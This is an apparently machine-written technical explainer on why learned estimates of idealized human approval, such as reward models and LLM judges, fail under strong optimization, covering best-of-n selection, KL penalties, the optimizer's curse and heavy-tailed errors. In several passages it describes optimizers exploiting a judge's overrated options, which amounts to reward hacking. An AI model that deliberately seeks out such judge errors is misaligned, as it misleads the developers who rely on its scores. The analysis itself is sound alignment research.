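# Why learned estimates of idealized human approval can fail under strong optimization

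## What is being estimated, and what does optimization do with the estimate?

An approval estimate is a score that a learned model gives to an option (an answer, a plan or a proposed action) as its guess at how much people would approve of that option if they were better informed and had reflected well. Developers of AI systems use these scores to compare models, train them and choose among their outputs. Over the options that a model ordinarily meets, its scores may closely match what people say they approve of. The scores become less reliable when someone searches for the highest one, because the search also favors, to some extent, options that the model overrates. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people optimize for it. The severity of the problem depends on certain statistical properties of the estimate's errors.

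### Approval on reflection

V stands for idealized human approval, meaning how far people would approve of an option if they were better informed and had reflected well. The idea predates machine learning. In an ideal-observer theory of ethics, an act is right if a fully informed and impartial observer would approve of it. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* contrasts its view with Roderick Firth's 1952 version, in which the observer knows every non-ethical fact. An ideal-advisor theory is based on what a fully informed version of a person would want the actual person to pursue, which can differ from what the informed version wants for itself. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone going to a film, who does well to look up the showing times, though a self who already knew them would have no wish to.

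Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applied the idea to AI. It proposed that a very powerful system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, so far as those extrapolated wishes agree. Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) tried to specify such a goal precisely. "Indirect normativity", a term he took from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, means specifying a process of reflection and letting that process determine the goal's content. Christiano's shorter essay on Arbital, *Indirect decision theory*, comes closest to V as used here. It defines the value of an action as how good he would judge it to be after an idealized process of reflection.

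These proposals differ on who reflects and for how long, and philosophers disagree about whether the reflection always has a single definite outcome. The mathematics requires a single number V for each option, so we assume for now that such a number exists.

### How a language model becomes an estimator

Developers commonly either describe the option to a language model and ask for a rating, or build a more elaborate judge by training a model further. *CAMEL* (2026) describes a judge of the second kind, EvalPlanner, which writes an evaluation plan, carries it out and then gives a verdict.

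The other route is a reward model. Developers usually take a language model and replace its word-predicting output with a layer that returns one number. They then show people pairs of answers to the same prompt and fit the model to the choices. In the standard Bradley–Terry form, the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b is

1 / (1 + e^(−(U(a) − U(b)))),

where U is the score. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so the zero point is arbitrary. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe the variant in which another AI model replaces the human raters. It is cheaper, but the scores then inherit the blind spots of the model that made the comparisons.

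*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) offers a recent example of the prompted kind. It compared moral ratings of short scenarios by people and by several language models, including GPT-4. On the original scenarios, the two sets of ratings were nearly identical. When the scenarios were reworded, people's ratings shifted a good deal (the correlation between their old and new ratings was only 0.54), GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's shifted much less, and the agreement between people and models weakened considerably. A test on the original scenarios alone would have made these models look like excellent estimators of human moral judgment in general.

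That comparison concerns what people actually approve of. Call this H. Between H and V there is a further gap, which Yudkowsky illustrates with a man called Fred. Fred wants a diamond, guesses which of two boxes holds it, and asks for that box. He has guessed wrong. Fred approves of receiving the box he named; a Fred who knew where the diamond was would not. The total error of an estimate is therefore a sum:

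U − V = (U − H) + (H − V).

Researchers can measure the first term by asking people. They cannot observe the second because, as Yudkowsky remarks, people have no display that shows their volition. When the extrapolation is short, researchers can instead tell Fred where the diamond is and ask him again. But people might be unable to understand some of the conclusions they would reach after long reflection, and asking again doesn't help in those cases. Ben-Moshe similarly worries that we have no clear way to find out how Firth's all-knowing observer would react.

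The two terms can also cancel. A judge model whose prompt says the diamond is in the other box will rate that box above the one Fred asked for. It will look mistaken when scored against Fred's ratings, even though its estimate of V is excellent. Agreement with human raters is therefore evidence about V only to the extent that the raters would give the same ratings with more information and more thought.

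### The error term and its tails

Put the estimate and the true value on a common scale and write X for the error, positive when the estimate overrates an option. Then

U = V + X.

This equation is always true because X is defined as whatever is left over. It does not require the error to be random noise, average zero, or be independent of V. Those are separate assumptions, and a theorem that uses them applies only where they hold. (Wang and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so an overrated option has a negative gap in their notation.)

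How good an estimate is depends on the options it is applied to. The ordinary cases are the distribution of options on which developers trained or tested the estimate. If the estimate is a judge of chatbot answers, for example, they are the prompts users typically send, paired with the answers a current model typically gives. People usually measure quality by the correlation between U and V over that distribution, which is 1 when the two lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. If X is independent of V and has half V's standard deviation, the correlation is 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, which most people would consider very good for a judge.

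Correlation is an average, though, so rare options hardly affect it. Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1 and the estimate overrates one in a billion ordinary options by 100. These errors add 100² × 10⁻⁹, or 0.00001, to the average squared error, which is too little to change any correlation coefficient at the precision people report. A test on ten thousand ordinary cases would almost certainly contain no such option.

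What happens far from the average depends on the tails of the distributions. A tail is heavy if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, meaning that e^(λt) · P(X > t) grows without limit as t increases, for every λ > 0. Otherwise it is light. With a light tail, very large values are usually only slightly larger than large ones. For example, a standard normal variable, which is light-tailed, has less than a 1% chance of exceeding 5 once it has exceeded 4, and the chance of exceeding a threshold by 1 more keeps shrinking as the threshold rises. With a heavy tail, much larger values remain fairly likely. Under the power law P(X > t) = 1/t³ for t above 1, a draw that has exceeded 4 has a 51% chance of exceeding 5, and one that has exceeded 40 has the same chance of exceeding 50.

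### Measuring how hard a search selects

The simplest way to optimize against a score is best of n, which draws n options independently from a starting distribution, scores them all, and keeps the top one. A similar method keeps an option from the top fraction of scores, such as the best thousandth. Both n and the fraction measure selection strength, meaning how extreme the chosen option's score is among the candidates.

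A third measure applies to any method that changes the distribution of outputs, including training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a new distribution q from a starting distribution p is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of log(q/p). It is zero if q and p are the same, and it grows as q gives more probability to outputs that were rare under p. If selection keeps only the top fraction f of outputs, each remaining output becomes 1/f times as likely as before, so the divergence is log(1/f).

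Best of n takes three steps. Replace each option's score by its rank u among all options, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the starting distribution u is uniform; the highest of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The log of the ratio is then log n + (n − 1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n for the highest draw, the divergence comes to

log n − (n − 1)/n.

For n = 1,000, that is 5.9 in natural-log units. Keeping only the top thousandth gives a slightly higher value, 6.9, because the best of a thousand draws falls outside the top thousandth about 37% of the time.

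Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is an upper bound. For example, if only two outputs are possible and they are equally likely, the divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, however many draws one takes, while the formula grows without limit. The gap arises because the same output can be drawn more than once. If no single output has probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is negligible for long texts that a model would almost never produce twice. Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact when every output has a different score and the scores have a continuous, strictly increasing distribution function.

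The figures below assume no ties. The last two columns give the median top score under the normal distribution and the power law above.

| n | KL divergence | Top score, normal | Top score, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 3.2 | 11 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 4.8 | 113 |

The same selection strength produces very different scores for different distributions. Mroueh proves that if the scores' tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, the average score can rise by at most σ√(2·KL), where σ measures the spread of the scores before selection. For the best of a thousand standard normal draws, this limit is 3.44, and the actual average is 3.24. The power law has heavier tails, so the limit does not apply to it. These results concern only the score, U. Neither n nor the KL divergence determines how much of the gain is V and how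 much is X.

KL divergence measures distance from the distribution that produced the candidates. If developers tested the judge on a different model's answers, or on easier prompts, an optimized output may be close to that distribution but far from anything they tested the judge on.

### Sampling an option and constructing one

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes most optimization as a variant of one simple scheme, in which the goal is to find an option, within a space of options, that a given function scores highly. It treats this scheme as the simplest model of an agent's choice. The scheme doesn't specify how the optimizer finds the option, which matters a great deal when the score is imperfect.

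Best of n samples n candidates without regard to the score, then chooses the one that scores highest. The chosen option therefore always comes from the starting distribution, and no option can become more than n times as likely as it was under that distribution. The peculiar options that score 100 too high are still the estimate's worst mistake, but they turn up only once in a billion ordinary cases, so best of 1,000 has about a one-in-a-million chance of choosing one.

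An optimizer can instead construct an option to score highly. It might adjust a text step by step in whatever direction raises the score, or work out what the judge rewards and write to that. The factor of n then no longer limits how likely a rare option is to be selected. If the search doesn't sample from the ordinary distribution, a capable optimizer may need only a few steps to reach an option that ordinary sampling would not produce in a billion attempts.

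Reinforcement learning, in which developers repeatedly adjust a model so that its outputs score better, lies between the two. Developers commonly subtract from the score a penalty of β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The ideal solution, which both Beirami and colleagues and Mroueh set out, multiplies each output's starting probability by e^(U/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. For the option that scores 100 too high, the extra factor is about 22,000 when β = 10, and the option stays rare. When β = 1, the factor is about 10⁴³, and the ideal solution almost always produces that option, even though its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 21, the natural log of a billion. Real training may never reach this solution, since the model has to produce such an output before training can reinforce it, but the penalty alone does not rule it out.

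If a developer reports that a judge correlates at 0.9 with careful human opinion, that figure applies to ordinary cases, but an optimizer by design returns an unusual one. How much can we infer from the correlation about the option the optimizer chooses?

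## Why does the top-scoring option fall short even when the estimate is good?

In the mildest form of Goodhart's law, V and the error X are independent and both normally distributed. We can then infer from a correlation of 0.9 that the top-scoring option will be worse than its score suggests and probably not the best one available, but still far better than an ordinary option.

Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) distinguished four mechanisms that can spoil a measure this way, and Manheim and Garrabrant developed them further in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). In one of the four, regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high estimate also selects for positive error. An option can score high because its true value V is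 high or because its error X is high, and the highest scorers usually have some of both. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable because every inexact measure produces it. *Goodhart Taxonomy* still ranks it as by far the most benign of the four, and advises people who face only this problem to keep choosing the option with the highest estimate.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional form does not seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The objection has some force because, with normal distributions, the same straight line relates the estimate to the expected true value for both ordinary options and the best of a million, so no regularity has collapsed. But the top option is still overrated, and a developer who takes its score at face value will be disappointed.

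### Why the tails come apart

Lewis's *Why the tails come apart* (2014) gives an informal explanation. Height helps in basketball, yet the tallest people are not the best players, and the tennis players with the fastest serves on record were not the best of their time. Lewis thinks this pattern is too common to be explained by a hidden cost in each case, such as the agility that very tall players might lose.

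His general explanation begins with a scatter plot of the options, with the estimate U on the horizontal axis and the true value V on the vertical. If U and V are correlated, the points typically fill a tilted ellipse. An ellipse has no sharp corner at the top right, so its rightmost point lies somewhat below its highest point. The option with the highest estimate is therefore not the option with the highest true value. A stronger correlation makes the ellipse narrower and brings the two points closer together, so it takes a larger sample to reveal the gap.

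Lewis also gives a toy model in which wealth is the sum of two independent, normally distributed traits, intelligence and conscientiousness, which count equally. Suppose ten people are 4 standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about 500 are 3 above. The smaller group is richer on average. But the most conscientious of the ten will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, while the most conscientious of the 500 will be about 3.0 above. Their totals are 5.5 and 6.0, so the richest person probably comes from the larger, less intelligent group.

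Intelligence corresponds here to the estimate, and wealth to the true value, V. One of the many options that score slightly below the top probably has a higher V than the top scorer. But we can't tell from the scores which one it is, and a typical option in that group is worse than the top scorer, so Lewis concludes that your best bet is still to follow the estimate. He acknowledges that the argument depends on the shape of the scatter plot. If the estimate and V are jointly normal, the plot is elliptical, and we can also calculate the size of the shortfall.

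### The best of a million

Let V and X be independent and normal, each with mean zero. Split V into a part proportional to the estimate and a remainder, V = kU + R, and choose k so that R and U are uncorrelated. The covariance of V and U is just Var V, because X is independent of V, so k must equal Var V / Var U. For jointly normal variables, being uncorrelated implies being independent. R therefore averages zero at every value of U, which gives

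E[V | U] = (Var V / Var U) · U.

The ratio equals the square of the correlation between U and V, and it is below 1 whenever there is any error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) proves this formula in an appendix, along with a variant for small errors. The variant still requires V to be normal, but the formula holds approximately for any continuous error distribution confined to a narrow enough range.

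Suppose the true value V has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with the score U. Then U has a variance of 1/0.81, or 1.235, and a standard deviation of 1.11. The error accounts for 0.235 of that variance, so its standard deviation is 0.48. The highest of a million standard normal draws averages 4.86, so the highest score among a million options averages 4.86 times 1.11, or 5.40. Multiplying by 0.81 gives the winner's expected true value, 4.38. Choosing the option with the highest V from the same million would give an average true value of 4.86.

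The estimate thus overrates the winner by 1.03, about twice the standard deviation of its error over ordinary cases. The loss from choosing with an imperfect estimate is much smaller, at 0.49. The gain over an option picked at random, whose expected value is zero, is 4.38, and only about six options in a million are that good. A winner with this score would be no better than average only if the remainder R were about ten of its standard deviations below zero.

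The same calculation works for any correlation ρ and any number of draws. In the normal case, the selected option's average true value is ρ times what a perfect judge would achieve. At a correlation of 0.9, the average loss is 0.15 for the best of ten options, 0.32 for the best of a thousand and 0.49 for the best of a million. At a correlation of 0.5, which would be poor for a judge, the best of a million still has an average true value of 2.43.

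The error does not have to be independent of V for the true value to keep rising. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, treat the case in which V and X are jointly normal with covariance c. They prove that, when V varies more than X, the expected true value above a high threshold u grows in proportion to u, with slope

(Var V + c) / (Var V + Var X + 2c).

The slope's numerator is the covariance of U and V, so a positive correlation over ordinary cases makes the slope positive, provided that U and V remain jointly normal all the way into the tail.

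### The falling correlation among top scorers

A developer might check a judge by testing whether higher scores still go with higher true values among its highest-scoring options. The results would look worrying even in the normal case. The figures below are for the same judge, with an overall correlation of 0.9. The last column gives the share of options in each top slice that would also be in the top slice of the same size if we ranked options by V.

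| Slice, ranked by U | Correlation inside the slice | Average V | Also in the top slice by V |
|---|---|---|---|
| All options | 0.90 | 0 | 100% |
| Top tenth | 0.65 | 1.58 | 69% |
| Top hundredth | 0.54 | 2.40 | 54% |
| Top millionth | 0.36 | 4.45 | 26% |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the correlation in the second column eventually falls to zero. If α is the top fraction and ε is the error's standard deviation divided by V's, the correlation inside the slice approaches

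1 / (ε · √(2 ln(1/α) − ln ln(1/α²) − ln 2π)).

This formula is exact only in the limit, and it gives values that are somewhat too high at the selection strengths in the table. For the top millionth, it gives 0.44, while the exact figure is 0.36. As the paper emphasizes, the decline is extremely slow. With this judge, the correlation inside the slice drops to 0.1 only when the slice contains about one option in 10⁹².

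El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the correlation between U and V among top scorers to test whether a measure has stopped being a good one. Here that correlation falls even though the judge is no less accurate. The options in a thin slice all have nearly the same score, so U varies little, while the spread of V around its expected value is 0.44 at every score. This lowers the correlation in any thin slice. In the middle tenth of scores it is only about 0.15, far lower than in the top tenth, although the judge is equally accurate there. Majka and El-Mhamdi therefore treat the correlation as only a first check and also look at the expected true value. They call it "benign" Goodhart when the correlation vanishes but the expected true value still climbs toward its maximum.

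The last column of the table illustrates tail dependence, a related idea from the statistics of extremes. The tail dependence of U and V is the probability that an option in the top slice by U is also in the top slice by V, in the limit as the slice shrinks toward nothing. Sibuya showed in *Bivariate extreme statistics, I* (1960) that this limit is zero for any jointly normal pair whose correlation is below 1. Even with a correlation of 0.999, the two top slices eventually share almost none of their options.

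Tail dependence sets a standard that rises with the selection, so an estimate can have zero tail dependence and still be useful at the extreme. To count as a success, an option in the top millionth by score must also be in the top millionth by true value. Our best-of-a-million winner has an expected true value of 4.38, which only about one option in 166,000 reaches. That misses the standard but is still exceptionally good. De Carvalho and Ramos (2012), in *Bivariate Extreme Statistics, II*, explain that zero tail dependence covers many cases, including some in which the association remains strong at quite high levels. They describe a second measure that distinguishes these cases. For normal pairs it equals the ordinary correlation, so for this judge it is still 0.9.

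### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts see the same overestimation when they estimate the value of several projects and recommend the one with the highest estimate, which usually turns out worse than predicted. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that this happens even if every individual estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, all the options have a true value of zero, and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then too high by an average of 0.85 with three options and 1.54 with ten.

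The general proof is short, and Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets it out in a few lines. Let i be the option with the highest estimate and j the option that is truly best. Then

U(i) − V(i) ≥ U(i) − V(j) ≥ U(j) − V(j).

The left inequality holds because no option has a higher true value than j, and the right one because no option has a higher estimate than i. The true values alone determine which option is j, so selection does not bias its estimate, and its average error is zero. The average error of the chosen option is therefore zero or more. The proof does not assume normality or that the errors of different options are independent. It shows only that the chosen option is overrated on average, and that option may still be an excellent choice. In Smith and Winkler's example, the disappointment is large, but all the options are equally good, so no other choice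 would have been better.

Smith and Winkler point out that estimates for different options often share components, such as an assumption about how much oil a field contains, and that positive correlation between errors should reduce the average disappointment. A judge that overrates every candidate by the same amount still ranks them correctly.

Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* combines the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and applies them to AI. If U is the goal that developers gave a powerful system and V is what people actually value, then a search for high U will tend to find places where U exceeds V, and a wider search will find larger discrepancies. The essay presents this as a central reason to expect small mistakes in specifying a goal to have large consequences. It also concedes that the conditions for the curse have not yet been stated convincingly, and it gives an exception.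 When U and V are jointly normal, picking the option with the highest U is the best strategy and will probably yield a very high V. So strong optimization can turn a good estimate into a disaster only if the errors depart from the simple normal model.

### Correcting the estimate

Smith and Winkler correct for this by treating each estimate as a noisy measurement and combining it with a prior, the distribution of true values expected before seeing the estimate. In the normal case, this gives the formula above, which moves each estimate toward the average. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It lowers our winner's score from 5.40 to 4.38, which equals its expected true value, so the winner no longer falls short of its score on average.

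If every option has the same prior and the same error variance, however, shrinkage multiplies every score by 0.81, so the same option stays at the top. The developer now has an unbiased forecast for that option but still loses 0.49 compared with a perfect judge, because the correction adds no information about which options are good.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this kind of correction on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions. The system scored them on a small set of questions and kept the highest-scoring one if it beat the current version. To measure each version's real quality, they also scored it on 600 separate questions. With selection sets of 16 questions, the winner's real advantage over the average of its round was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage,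 depending on the model and task. The winners' measured advantages were off by 5.0 percentage points on average, and shrinking them by a factor estimated from the system's own data reduced this error to 0.6 points. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026), a study of language-model leaderboards, likewise found that correcting the winning score reduced its inflation, but nearly tied models remained hard to rank.

Garrabrant recommends a simpler way to avoid an inflated figure, which is to choose an option with one estimate and evaluate it with another whose errors are independent. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions not used in selection, the average bias in the reported improvement disappeared, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

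### When unequal errors change the choice

Choosing the top-scoring option can fail to do better on average than not optimizing when the errors are more spread out for some options than for others, even if every error is normal and unbiased. A commenter on *Goodhart's Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment* argues that people overestimate the optimizer's curse, because if some options are better than others, an optimizer will be disappointed but will still do better on average than someone who doesn't optimize. This is right when the errors are equally spread for every option.

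Yudkowsky gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate will be about $12 among the good options and about $96 among the bad ones. Choosing the option with the highest estimate selects a bad one about 90% of the time, for an average result of about −$17. Optimization is harmful here, since picking at random would average −$5.

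Shrinkage puts a good option first in this example. Suppose the decision-maker knows how noisy each estimate is but not which group is better, and uses the same normal prior for all ten options, with the pool's mean of −$5 and standard deviation of $15. The shrinkage factor for the precise estimates is 225/229, or 0.98, so $12.30 becomes about $12. The factor for the noisy ones is 225/10,225, or 0.02, so $96 becomes about −$3. In general, if the prior mean is zero, the ratio of a noisier positive estimate to a more precise one must exceed the inverse ratio of their shrinkage factors for the noisier one to rank higher. With V's standard deviation at 1, a score of 4 from our judge should rank above a score of 6 from a judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, since 0.81 × 4 is 3.24 and 0.5 × 6 is 3.

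Errors are also unequal whenever one option is to change nothing, because the gain from that option is exactly zero and needs no estimate. Hu and Tang's system could keep the current version, and after the first round only 4% to 39% of the rewrites improved on it, depending on the setting. If the average rewrite has a true effect μ below zero, true effects have variance s² and independent measurement errors have variance e², the Bayesian rule is to accept a rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds −μe²/s². For example, if the average rewrite lowers the true score by 3 points, true effects have a standard deviation of 4 points and errors have one of 8, the measured gain has to exceed 12 points. A system that accepts every positive measured gain can get steadily worse while reporting an improvement at each step. In complete runs, however, a calibrated version of the Bayesian rule did no better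 than accepting any rewrite with a higher score. Hu and Tang suggest that reusing the same questions may already have supplied a threshold, because the current version had won partly by luck and was therefore hard to beat.

Shrinkage is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the expected true value rises with the score, and equal error variance does not ensure this. Demski and Garrabrant give an example in which V is normal with variance 1 and the error is either +10 or −10, with equal probability. A score of 8 almost certainly means a true value of −2, and a score of −7 means a true value of 3, so a Bayesian can infer V from the score nearly perfectly. With two options, choosing by the inferred value instead of the raw score doubles the average true value of the choice, from 0.28 to 0.56. With a million options, the two methods perform almost equally well, because the highest raw score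 already belongs to the best of the half million or so options that received +10. The correlation between U and V is only 0.1, yet selecting the highest raw score from a million options obtains about 97% of the available improvement. Without normality, the correlation no longer gives this fraction, and here it is far too low.

All of these corrections depend on knowing how the errors behave. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probability distributions would come from. Demski and Garrabrant add that a Bayesian estimate is trustworthy only if the prior allows for the way the world is, and that the calculation is often intractable. Yudkowsky objects that a corrected score is still an estimate of V, so if it understates the uncertainty about some options, a wide enough search will tend to find them. The factor of 0.81 also assumes that large errors are as rare as in a normal distribution, where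 an error of 5 would be more than ten standard deviations from the mean. If errors of that size are more common than true values of that size, a score of 5.40 may be mostly error.

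## What happens when large errors are more common than large true values?

When large errors are much more common than large true values, the top-scoring option may be little better than an ordinary one. This can happen even if the errors are independent of V, average zero and are almost harmless in ordinary cases. The result depends on how the tail of the errors compares with the tail of the true values.

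### The slope formula

Let V be normal with mean zero and variance s², and let the error X be independent of V, with density f. The score U = V + X then has the density

p(u) = ∫ φ(u − x) f(x) dx,

where φ is the normal density of V. The derivative of φ at v is −(v/s²)·φ(v), so differentiating under the integral gives

p′(u) = −(1/s²) ∫ (u − x) φ(u − x) f(x) dx.

If the score is u and the error is x, the true value is u − x. The integral therefore adds up the possible true values, each weighted by how often it occurs together with a score of u, and equals E[V | U = u] · p(u). Dividing by p(u) leaves

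E[V | U = u] = −s² · p′(u)/p(u),

which is −s² times the slope of log p at u. Averaging over all scores above a threshold t gives a companion formula, E[V | U > t] = s² · p(t)/P(U > t). In both, expected V is high where scores are thinning out fast and low where they are thinning out slowly.

This is related to Tweedie's formula, which *Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating* (2026) gives for the opposite case, where a normal error is added to a true value with any distribution. The expected true value is then u plus the error variance times the same slope. Geneticists use Tweedie's formula to correct the inflated effect estimates of genes that stand out in a large study. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* explains that they can estimate p from the observed effects without knowing how the true effects are distributed. The version with a normal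 V and non-normal errors has a precedent in the Masreliez estimator, which engineers use to track a moving system. *State Estimation for Linear Systems with Non-Gaussian Measurement Noise via Dynamic Programming* (2025) compares that estimator with a method that needs less computation.

### Three judges with the same correlation

Suppose V has a standard deviation of 1, and three judges each have a correlation of 0.9 with it over ordinary cases. Each judge's errors then have a standard deviation of 0.48, and the judges differ only in the shape of their error distributions.

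If the errors are normal, log p is a downward parabola whose slope steepens in proportion to u. The formula then gives 0.81u, the same straight line as before, so expected V rises without limit as u increases.

Double-exponential errors have a density proportional to e^(−|x|/0.34), so their log-density falls linearly on each side of zero. At high scores, log p also approaches a straight line, with slope −1/0.34, so expected V levels off at 1/0.34, or about 2.9.

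The third judge's errors follow a Student-t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. Its density looks like a bell curve in the middle but falls only as 1/x⁴ in the tails. At high scores, log p is therefore roughly −4 log u plus a constant. The slope of log p is then roughly −4/u, so expected V eventually shrinks as 4/u.

| Score | Expected V, normal errors | Expected V, double-exponential errors | Expected V, Student-t errors |
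|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| Share of options above 10 | 1 in 10¹⁹ | 1 in 140 billion | 1 in 40,000 |

The three judges behave nearly the same up to a score of 3. Each scores about four options in a thousand above 3, and the expected true values at that score differ by less than 0.2. At higher scores, the expected true values diverge quickly. With Student-t errors, the expected true value V peaks at about 2.3, at a score of 3.3, and falls to 0.4 at a score of 10.

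More search can then make the result worse. With Student-t errors, the highest-scoring of a hundred options has an average true value of about 2.0, compared with about 1.7 for a thousand options and only 0.12 for a million. With normal errors, the averages are 2.3, 2.9 and 4.4. The top score among a million options with Student-t errors is typically above 30, and nearly all of it is error.

Statisticians have studied this effect for decades as a problem of conflicting evidence. Here the prior makes a true value of 10 almost impossible, but the judge's score suggests that value. *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution* (O'Hagan and Pericchi, 2012) reviews the theory. A model built on normal distributions typically produces a compromise that may fit neither source. A model with heavy tails typically favors one source and wholly or partly rejects the other as the conflict grows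 more extreme. The score is the rejected source for the third judge.

### Why one component takes over

The difference is easier to see on a graph with the error X on one axis, the true value V on the other, and contours joining points of equal probability density. The options with a score of 10 lie on the diagonal line V + X = 10, and the most likely one is where that line touches the highest contour it reaches.

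Suppose true value and error are independent, each with a density proportional to e^(−|x|^c), and they add up to a score of 10. With c = 2, as in a normal distribution, the contours of equal joint density bulge outward. The joint density is proportional to e^(−50) when each component contributes 5, but to e^(−100) when one contributes all 10, so high scorers tend to have a good deal of both. With c = 1/2, the contours bend inward. An even split now gives about e^(−4.5), while taking everything from one component gives about e^(−3.2), so the most likely high scorers are almost all value or almost all error. With c = 1, the contours are straight, and all splits between the two components are equally likely. When the contours bend inward and one component has a heavier tail, a high score is more likely to come mostly from that component.

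*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) formalizes this picture in two theorems about selecting options whose score exceeds a threshold t, as t grows without bound. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

One theorem gives conditions under which selection achieves nothing. X must be subexponential, a slightly stronger property than having a heavy tail. It means that when the sum of two independent errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it. Power laws and log-normal distributions qualify. In addition, V's tail must be sufficiently thinner than X's, so that for some p > 1

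t^p · P(V > t) / P(X > t) → 0.

Under these conditions E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V], the average with no selection at all. The Student-t judge meets both conditions.

By the other theorem, E[V | U > t] tends to infinity if V has no upper bound and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to zero. Normal errors meet the condition on X. Double-exponential errors narrowly fail it, because their ratio stays at about 0.05. Their tail is light by the usual definition, but expected V levels off at 2.9. Light-tailed errors are therefore not quite enough for expected V to grow without limit; the tail has to be lighter than every exponential.

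The requirement that p exceed 1 also matters. Suppose P(V > t) = 1/t³ and P(X > t) = 1/t^2.5, so the errors have a slightly heavier tail than the true values. Among options scoring above 10,000, about 99 in 100 scored that high because of error, and most of those have little true value. The remaining one in a hundred have an average true value of 15,000, which brings expected V for the whole group to about 150. This expected value keeps growing as the threshold rises.

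Kwa and colleagues call the failure "catastrophic Goodhart", but the result is only a return to baseline, meaning that strong selection leaves expected V where it was without selection. If the errors are independent of V, so that they have the same distribution at every level of V, selection cannot lower expected V, however heavy the tails are. This is because an option with a higher V always has at least as good a chance of clearing a given threshold or winning a best-of-n contest. How bad the baseline is depends on the candidates. For a chatbot it may be an ordinary answer, but if developers rely on selection to pick out the safe plans of a system that mostly produces unsafe ones, a return to baseline means an unsafe plan.

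### When true value has a ceiling

Approval may have a maximum, since people can be only so pleased with an answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze the case where V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors are independent of V. The errors in these examples are always positive.

If the errors are exponential with rate λ, selection stops mattering once the threshold reaches 1. Above that point, raising the threshold by any amount reduces the number of qualifying options at every level of V by the same factor, so the mix of options stays the same. Expected V is then

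1/(1 − e^(−λ)) − 1/λ.

When the correlation over ordinary cases is 0.9, λ is about 7.2 and the plateau is 0.86, compared with 0.5 for a random option. The threshold of 1 corresponds to the top 14% of scores, and selecting more strictly than that makes no difference.

With power-law errors, expected V rises and then falls as the threshold increases. Suppose the error density falls as x^(−3.5). An option with true value v then clears a high threshold m with probability proportional to (m − v)^(−2.5). At m = 10, the best possible option is only 30% more likely to clear the threshold than the worst possible one. At m = 100, the advantage is under 3%, and expected V returns to 0.5 as the advantage disappears.

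As the average true value of the top options falls, score and true value become negatively correlated among them. When errors follow a power law, the larger the error an option needs to clear the threshold, the further it tends to overshoot. Poor options need larger errors, so those that clear the threshold score higher on average than better options do. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the strong form of Goodhart's law and describe further optimization as harmful. It is harmful compared with stopping earlier, but the average true value never drops below what it would be without selection.

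They also simulated log-normal errors, and the expected value seemed to rise, fall and then rise again to a new high. They could not prove this and warn that the computation may be unreliable. The theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies here because log-normal errors are subexponential and a bounded V has no tail, so any second rise must be temporary.

If true values (V) and errors (X) both follow power laws, the effect of stronger selection depends on which has the heavier tail. If the true values do, the correlation between score and true value among the top options approaches 1, so the measure improves as selection gets stronger. If the errors do, that correlation becomes negative before approaching zero. This harmful effect can appear very late; in a numerical example with small errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found it only when selection reached about one option in four million.

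### Why a small KL divergence gives no protection

If U has a heavy tail, keeping the KL divergence from the starting model small does not limit the average score. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high mean while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily small.

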